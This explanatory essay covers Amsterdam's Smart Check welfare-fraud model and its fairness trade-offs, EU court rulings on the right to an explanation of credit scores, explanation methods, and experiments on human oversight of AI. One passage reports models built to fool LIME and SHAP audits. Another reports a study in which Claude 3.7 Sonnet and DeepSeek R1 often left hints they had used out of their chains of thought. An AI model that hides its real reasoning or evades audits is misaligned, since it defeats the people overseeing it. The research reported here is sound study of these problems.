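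The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. This advisory body had up to fifteen members, who were benefit recipients and representatives of groups that spoke for them. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, and it remained unconvinced after two further meetings. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the reporters.

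In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists the council's objections. Members thought it was discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of possible fraud. They also thought the city was processing a great deal of personal data to catch very few people, and they objected to its use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

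In its letter, the council estimated that around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. When fraud is that rare, even a good model is wrong about most of the people it flags. Among 1,000 applicants, 30 would be committing fraud. A model that caught 24 of them and flagged a tenth of the other 970 would wrongly flag 97 people. Smart Check was also meant to flag honest mistakes, so more of its flags could be correct, but investigators would then investigate people who had not tried to cheat.

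The city removed age and cut the number of variables, then carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have agreed in any case, because he saw "too much emotion" in it about the benefit system. He may have been right about the members' mood, but removing age addressed only their first objection. Elected politicians had little say either. The city council heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot, and the Green Party member Elisabeth IJmker felt it was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

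### Fair by which measure?

Fairness can mean several things in a system like this, and some of them cannot all hold at once. Suppose that there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, and that 100 people in group A and 200 in group B have made a serious error in their application. In each group, the model finds half of the errors, and half of its flags are right. It then flags 100 people in A, 50 of them wrongly, and 200 people in B, 100 of them wrongly. A flagged person in either group has an even chance of having made a serious error. But the model has flagged 50 of the 900 people in A who made no serious error, or 5.6 percent, and 100 of the 800 such people in B, or 12.5 percent, so those in B are more than twice as likely to face an investigator.

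A better program cannot simply remove this difference. The share of innocent people whom a model flags equals the share of errors it finds, times the number of wrong flags for each right one, times the number of people with errors for each innocent person. In the example, that is

- for group A: ½ × 1 × 100/900 = 5.6 percent
- for group B: ½ × 1 × 200/800 = 12.5 percent

If the first two numbers are the same in both groups but the third is not, the results must differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags or finds no errors. Suppose the city set a stricter threshold for group B, so that the model flagged only 5.6 percent of its innocent people, about 44 of them. Even if it still found 100 errors there, a flag would be right 69 percent of the time in B and 50 percent in A. If it found fewer, it would miss a larger share of the errors in B than in A.

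Smart Check's first version shows the conflict in real figures, which Lighthouse Reports calculated for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of people not worth investigating whom it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
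| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and it wrongly flagged more of them. But its flags on Dutch citizens were more likely to be mistakes. Judging from the figures, about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as worth investigating, against 47 percent of the Dutch. That gap is open to doubt, because city staff decided which applicants were worth investigating.

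Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged (13.70 and 17.68 percent in the table). It reasoned that every group should bear an equal burden of needless investigations. The city decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because it thought this measured the efficiency of the predictions rather than their effect on vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible but political, and a team of officials and data scientists made it before the elected council had discussed the project.

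### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tested the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators then looked again at the people it had flagged, without any consequences for them. On the city's chosen measure, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men, as the Pulitzer Center's article reports.

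Unusually, the city measured its caseworkers in the same way. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. For applicants who had not been worth investigating, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between being investigation-worthy and inputs that correlated with a non-Western nationality. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

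But the correction substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it treats such a trade-off as mathematically certain whenever the groups' true rates differ. Equality on every measure at once is then impossible, but a poor model can sometimes improve on several measures together. The reweighting also made things worse for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city missed this because it had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that even a model that treated migrants fairly overall might be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

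In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. It led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

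The model flagged extra people because it had learned from cases in which more than half of the people warranted investigation, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained why the direction of the bias changed. The new direction matched the caseworkers' pattern, but the model and the caseworkers were never compared directly in the pilot because the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening.

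The city's own account is more favorable to the model. The final evaluation on Openresearch.amsterdam appears to show Smart Check performing better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags and an inconclusive result on bias. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because the organization published the code and figures behind it, but its journalists could not check those figures directly against the data. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of altered numbers and found that they largely agreed with internal reports, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

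Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. De Koning and others on the team wanted about twelve more months to improve the model, though de Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the contract with Deloitte.

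### Did openness work?

The case for openness is strong. Amsterdam tested its model for bias, found it, and stopped the project before the model went into routine use. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. The journalists' tests also found the problem with parents that the city had missed. If the Post Office had treated Horizon this way, hundreds of people might not have been convicted.

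De Zwart said that the city used every recommended safeguard and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may use data on other people's past behaviour to judge how a citizen will behave, and he asked why the city did not build a program to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought that the real problems were the rising cost of living, the constant demand for documents and the city's distrust of recipients, all of which would have remained even with a perfectly even-handed model.

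The difficulty with their position is that applicants were still under suspicion after the city stopped the model. Applications went back to the caseworkers, and the city had measured bias in their decisions too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision", and the ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human officials. Van der Vliet replied that the recipients had always said the old process was discriminatory. Their complaint was about how the city treated applicants, whether a person or a model screened them.

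The recipients had the better argument about whether to build the model. Smart Check failed by the city's own standard, but the tests could not show whether the city should be screening people this way. If the pilot had gone well, the city would presumably have kept the model over the recipients' objections. The project's most useful result was the discovery that caseworkers were biased, which the city could have made without a model by checking a sample of past decisions for a small part of the money. It could still do such a check every year.

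Chen's question has a partial answer. A fault in a model affects everyone the model scores, as the designers' misreading of the student grant rules did, and may be harder for applicants to contest than a caseworker's prejudice. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". These are reasons to be stricter with models, but caseworkers still need scrutiny too.

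### What Dutch authorities have done since

The state promised each recognised victim of the childcare scandal at least €30,000, and it has spent years assessing claims for further damage. It also set up the national Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that six of the nine government algorithms it tested did not meet its standards.

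The register has been slow to fill. The campaign group Open State (2024) found that the ministries together had supplied only 4 percent of the register's entries. Open State also points to later cases of discrimination, including one at the agency that pays student grants. The government apologised for that agency's fraud checks in 2024 and decided to repay the students affected.

An entry in the register is also reliable only if the city keeps it up to date. The city last changed Smart Check's entry in September 2025 and marked the model as out of use. Yet the page still includes claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than a staff member at assessing which applications to investigate.

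Amsterdam has not given up algorithms in general. In October 2023, a month before the pilot ended, its executive replied to the city's audit office that doing without them entirely was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI again for welfare applications: "Niente, zero, nada." The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

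The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. A year later the city created a successor with six to twelve members. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but can still reject it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes the people who know most about Smart Check. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* presents the project as an example of participation to which the old council "provided valuable input".

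At national level, a paper from the 2025–26 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, allows public bodies to keep some risk models wholly or partly out of the register if they can justify it, because fraudsters might study the risk indicators and adapt. The worry is reasonable for an input such as declared assets, which applicants can misstate, but it does not justify hiding an input such as nationality, which they cannot change to fool a model. If an agency does not publish its list of inputs, the people it scores cannot tell which kind it is hiding.

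## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

Private companies score people too, and they usually treat the method as a trade secret. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her as not creditworthy. The operator relied on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the company had reached this result. She won a final ruling in 2019, but in 2025 the courts were still deciding what the company had to tell her.

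### A final ruling that nobody enforced

CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her any more. It had already told her that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic facts about her. On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court decided that this information was not enough for her to understand how the company had predicted her behaviour.

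The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to do so because it considered that Dun & Bradstreet had met its duty, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert said this should include the data the company had used about CK, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation against other results.

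She had good reason to check it, because the score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court worried that a right to information would be useless if a company could supply false information. In February 2022 it sent a series of questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. The CJEU suspended the case that December because it first had to decide, in a German case, whether a credit agency makes decisions at all.

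### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to see the data a company holds about them and, for decisions covered by Article 22, to get meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

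SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that none of this applied to its scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

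In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The Court held that calculating a score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refused applicants whose score was too low. The CJEU also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it, while SCHUFA would know but have no duty to explain. Under the ruling, an agency also needs one of the three exceptions before it produces such scores, whether or not anybody complains.

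"Draws strongly" is a vague test, though. A bank could ask an employee to consider the score along with the applicant's other papers and then claim that the score was only one of several factors. The applicant would need the bank's internal records to disprove that.

### What the company has to explain

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it does not, because the regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in a recital, which is part of the preamble and not binding in itself. The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. It read Article 15 together with the recital and found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result. The Court reasoned that a person who cannot understand why a decision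 went against her cannot effectively contest it.

The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, since most people could not follow either. The company must still provide an explanation she can understand, even if the calculation is complicated. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the Vienna court established that CK's real assessment differed from the score she had been shown, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain the difference.

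A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, but the CJEU ruled that a country may not decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

This was a clear improvement on SCHUFA's position, which let the company judge the importance of its own secrets. The ruling is weaker on verification. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation's accuracy herself, but the CJEU only requires the company to explain what it really did. A judge or an official may therefore have to check it, which takes time and an expert, as CK's case had already shown.

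The CJEU does not decide the underlying dispute (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025), so CK's case went back to Vienna. Twelve days after the judgment, without waiting for the outcome, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade body that represents credit agencies to make its members aware of the ruling.

### Three explanations of one score

Suppose a phone company calculates a credit score with this formula and accepts anyone who scores at least 500:

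score = 300 + 0.1 × monthly income in euros − 50 × number of late payments

An applicant who earns €2,400 a month and has made one late payment scores 300 + 240 − 50 = 490, so the company refuses her.

The company could explain the refusal by showing her the formula. This one is simple enough that she could work out her own score, notice if the company had recorded a late payment she never made, and predict what would happen if she applied again.

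The company could instead give her an attribution, which divides the result among the inputs. This requires comparing her with something, often the average applicant.

| | Applicant | Average applicant | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €2,800 | −40 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.5 | −25 |
| Score | 490 | 555 | −65 |

The effects add up to the whole difference between the two scores, and income appears to be the main reason for the refusal. But suppose the company compares her with a customer who earns €2,500, has never paid late and therefore scores 550. Income then accounts for −10 points and the late payment for −50. Both attributions are correct, so a company can make either reason look more important by choosing which customer to compare her with.

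A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed her result. She needed 10 more points, so an extra €100 of monthly income would have been enough. Having no late payment would also have been enough, raising her score to 540. The CJEU suggested this kind of explanation, and it is probably the most useful kind for someone who wants a phone. But she cannot undo a late payment, and the company has not promised to accept her if she finds a better-paid job. If it raises the pass mark to 520 in the meantime, it will refuse her again.

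### When nobody can read the formula

In the example, each late payment always lowers the score by 50 points, whatever the applicant earns. Complex models rarely work like that, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. A model might take off 60 points only if an applicant has both a low income and a late payment. Starting from an applicant with neither, lowering the income first changes nothing, and adding the late payment then takes off 60 points. In the opposite order, the low income appears to take off all 60. SHAP, a widely used method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, averages over all the possible orders and gives each input −30. That is a reasonable way to divide the lost points, but it doesn't show that correcting either input alone would have restored all 60.

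A large model may have hundreds of inputs that interact in this way, so explanation programs tend to test it from the outside, without examining its internal workings. They feed it many altered versions of the applicant's data, record how the score changes, and summarise the pattern in a few numbers. LIME, another common method, fits a simple formula like the one above to the model's behaviour near the applicant. Because the formula only approximates the model, it can give the wrong reasons for the result.

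A dishonest company can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that judged real people by race but switched to an innocuous factor when they detected the artificial inputs that explanation programs generate. The explanations often named the innocuous factor and left out race. Explanations can be unreliable even when a company is honest. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods may do no better than random guessing at some basic tasks, including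 telling a person which change would improve her result. This does not mean the methods always fail, but a customer cannot tell when they have.

Language models can write much more readable explanations, but these may be no more faithful to how a decision was made. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into exam-style questions. In cases where the model had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought included it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, and the experiment did not involve credit decisions, but it gives lenders a reason to check a model's explanation of a refusal before passing it on.

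Counterfactuals are more reliable here because someone with access to the model can test them. If the company tells the applicant that €100 more income would have been enough, an inspector can add that to her income, rerun the model and see whether she passes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 partly because they don't require explaining the model's inner workings. But a true counterfactual can still mislead by omission. A lender whose model used postcodes could truthfully tell a customer that she would have passed if she had earned €300 more a month, without mentioning that she would also have passed if she had lived across the street.

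Researchers know much less about whether these explanations help the people who receive them. In 2025 Ashley Suh and colleagues searched for papers on explainable AI and found 18,254, of which only 128, or 0.7 percent, reported a study with human participants. A keyword search will miss some studies, and many of the papers were never meant for the public, but the figure is still very low. The results of existing studies are not all encouraging either. In one, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

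The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, which turned out to be biased, but there was at least no doubt that an explanation of an individual score matched the calculation. A credit agency that chooses a more complex model should at least have to show how much better that model predicts than a readable one.

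### What explanations are for

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the fullest defence of these demands in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She begins by noting that banks, employers and public offices have great power over people who often cannot avoid dealing with them. These people have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent their own interests to those who decide and to pursue their goals under the institution's rules. They need to know the rules before a decision so that they can plan, as when someone pays off a debt before applying for a mortgage. Afterwards, they need this knowledge to recognise a mistake or an unfair rule and hold the institution to account. Vredenburgh argues that this interest is important enough to justify a right to explanation, even though explanations cost money and requiring them may rule out some useful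 models.

Vredenburgh thinks people need to know both which rules led to a decision and what justifies those rules. The applicant who scored 490 can see from the formula that a late payment lowers the score by 50 points, but not why it should count as much as €500 of monthly income. The ruling in CK's case deals mainly with the procedure a company applied, so it gives people less than Vredenburgh thinks they are owed.

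One objection is that an explanation gives people little if they can't change the result. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made a version of it in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), warning that individual rights to information can create an illusion of control because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them. They thought other tools, such as requiring companies to assess a system's risks before using it, might do more good. CK's experience supports them. She had a regulator's order and a final judgment on her side, and the company still told her nothing more. Few people would go through years of litigation over a contract worth €10 a month.

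The objection is strongest where an explanation is meant to help someone contest a decision. A customer who learns that the company has confused her with somebody else needs a person at the company who is obliged to correct the mistake. But the power to contest a decision is also of little use without information. The subpostmasters had a full criminal trial but no access to the error logs. The objection is weaker where an explanation helps someone plan. An applicant who learns that she needs another €100 a month can use that information without anyone's cooperation, at least if the formula stays the same. The company still has power over her, however, because it sets the formula.

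### The law in late 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under its version of Article 22, a company could claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) objects, in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), that automation could then become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. This is a serious concern for credit scoring, since a lender could build its whole service around instant decisions and then call them necessary.

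The change may not survive. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop it. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains that talks on the final text can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position. In mid-November the proposal was still pending, so Articles 15 and 22 remained in force as the CJEU had interpreted them.

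The Council's text would also let companies refuse some requests for access to personal data. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that a request could count as excessive if the company can show "an abusive intention", for instance when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. This ground is narrow, but the company decides first, and a customer who disagrees has to complain or sue. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that finds the Commission's proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. These include Uber drivers, who have used access requests to defend their rights.

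A second right to an explanation comes from Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. It also covers only AI, so it would probably not apply to a formula that people wrote themselves, like the one in the example.

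In June 2026 the EU adopted amendments that postpone the main duties for high-risk systems. For credit scoring, the duties now start in December 2027. It is less clear whether people must wait that long to use Article 86, which is separate from those duties but depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system.

Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. A bank that has an employee approve each refusal might escape Article 22, but it would still owe the customer an explanation under Article 86.

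## An experiment on whether human overseers correct a discriminatory AI

European law relies heavily on people who can overrule software. A bank employee who approves automated refusals is supposed to notice when a score is unfair, and Amsterdam planned to have staff review everyone Smart Check flagged, although its caseworkers had biases of their own. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested whether such reviewers correct a discriminatory system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 professionals from human resources (HR) and banking in Italy and Germany.

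### How the experiment worked

The researchers wanted the professionals to choose between real people, so they first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. To imitate work, the applicants added up sets of four small numbers for five minutes, completing 61 sums on average. To imitate borrowing, they decided how much to repay on a loan of 100 points that a project turned into 300. They could choose any amount, and on average they chose 108.

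The team then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The fair version used age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence, which stood in for a job interview. The discriminatory version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers had first tried to make the fair version by changing how much each case counted in training, as Amsterdam did, but they could not protect gender and nationality at the same time, so they left both out. "Fair" therefore means only that the model did not use gender or nationality. Smart Check did not use them either and was still biased.

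Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair system and 477 had advice from the discriminatory one. The systems graded each applicant, overall and on each characteristic, from two minuses to two pluses. The researchers told the professionals whether their system took gender and nationality into account, warned them that relying on the discriminatory system could lead them to discriminate, and said they could ignore the grades.

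The professionals could earn a little money from their choices. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had completed more sums, and bankers earned whatever their borrower repaid, at €4.30 per 100 points. Before choosing, the professionals also stated which characteristics mattered to them and whom they preferred, so the researchers could compare these preferences with the actual choices.

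### Neither system persuaded them much

When a system graded one applicant two levels above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one.

The advice still had some effect. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 percent of the time. They also tended to favour Germans. The fair system's advice reduced the preference for women. The discriminatory system's advice pushed choices towards men, though it is unclear how far. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their summary that it introduced a bias against women, but in their detailed analysis they describe a weaker preference for women overall and a reversal among male professionals.

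The result for nationality is clearer. Professionals who used the discriminatory system chose Italians less often, and the change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. The fair system did not help much, because German professionals who used it remained as biased against Italians as those without advice.

The professionals would have earned more by following either system.

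| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers whom bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers whom the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed by the people whom recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed by the people whom the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Professionals without advice did no better than random selection, and advice did not improve their results. The systems' advantage may be overstated, since the researchers did not test the finished models on a separate set of applicants. The table also shows that the discriminatory system's recommendations paid best, so the design awkwardly rewarded people for discriminating, as a real employer or bank sometimes might.

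The JRC's two descriptions of the result are both accurate but differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024), the JRC unit behind the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system was fair. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the overseers showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The professionals failed as overseers mainly because they rejected good and bad advice alike.

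The researchers also tested whether a fair system might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and an employer hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. If an accurate system gives him both figures, he hires the man. Without the system, he might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no evidence of this effect, as the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI. That is only partly reassuring, because it also means that a fair system did not reduce the influence of those preferences.

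### What the professionals said

Professionals who used the discriminatory system rated it no less fair than the others rated the fair one, even though the researchers had told them what it did. Those who said they had relied on their system were no more likely to have followed it. An organisation therefore learns little about how its overseers use the software by asking them.

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. Most liked using AI to process data but doubted that it could judge a candidate's softer qualities, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule it. They also wanted to know how their decisions turned out. A recruiter may wait a year to learn whether a new employee is any good, and never learns how the rejected candidate would have done.

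Some of them thought that the AI judged each characteristic separately, whereas a person considers how they fit together. This was a misunderstanding of the models, and the researchers believe they encouraged it by explaining the recommendations with LIME, which made the models look like simple sums.

The interviewees generally put their employer's interests and instructions before their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent two professions, but this attitude is common enough at work, and it limits what oversight can do. An employee may catch a mistake that her employer would also want to correct, but she is much less likely to resist discrimination that her employer wants or tolerates, particularly if the employer can dismiss her.

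### Trusting the machine too much

In many other settings, overseers make the opposite mistake. They follow automated advice even when it is wrong, or overlook a problem because the machine has not pointed it out, a tendency called automation bias. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, mentions drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers and an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object.

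People are more likely to accept a machine's advice without checking it when they are short of time. Software can produce recommendations faster than anyone can examine them, so an official with two minutes per file can do little more than look for obvious mistakes. Supervising AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on their own, is even harder, because an agent may take hundreds more actions while a person reads about one.

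In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate a task because they think people do it badly, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice but has to step in when the situation is unusual and the task is hardest. People are also bad at watching a machine that almost always works, because their attention soon drifts.

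A 2025 study suggests that doctors' skills can decline quickly once they start using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before the clinics introduced the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the figure for colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4 percent. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Airlines try to prevent this loss of skill by having pilots fly by hand from time to time.

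Chatbots may make overreliance worse because they supply reasons along with an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the result "cognitive surrender", adopting the AI's judgment as one's own without thinking it through. They ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Participants solved puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

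Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, these participants scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without a chatbot when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback made them reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but some wrong answers still misled them.

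These people trusted the AI too much, while the JRC's professionals trusted it too little. The tasks may explain the difference, since most people have opinions about whom to hire, but few have a prior opinion about the price of a ball. If so, overseers will tend to overrule software where they have prejudices and defer to it where they have no view, which is nearly the opposite of what good oversight requires.

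### Who takes the blame

An overseer who cannot prevent an error may still be held responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, which protects the company that built it.

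A crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her description fairly well. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to predict her path. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to sit behind the wheel and intervene, had been looking down. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had assigned one person to watch the road for hours while the car drove itself.

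If an office employee signs every automated refusal, the company can present each one as her decision, even if she had neither the time nor the information to make it.

### When an overseer adds errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. An overseer rejects 30 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones, and each rejection reverses the decision. She corrects 30 errors, which leaves 70, but she also overturns 45 of the 900 right recommendations. That makes 115 errors in total, 15 more than there would have been without her.

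Let w be the number of wrong recommendations, c the share of them that she rejects, and f the share of right recommendations that she rejects. Then

final errors = w × (1 − c) + (1,000 − w) × f

Oversight reduces the number of errors only if w × c is greater than (1,000 − w) × f, which is the same as

c / f > (1,000 − w) / w

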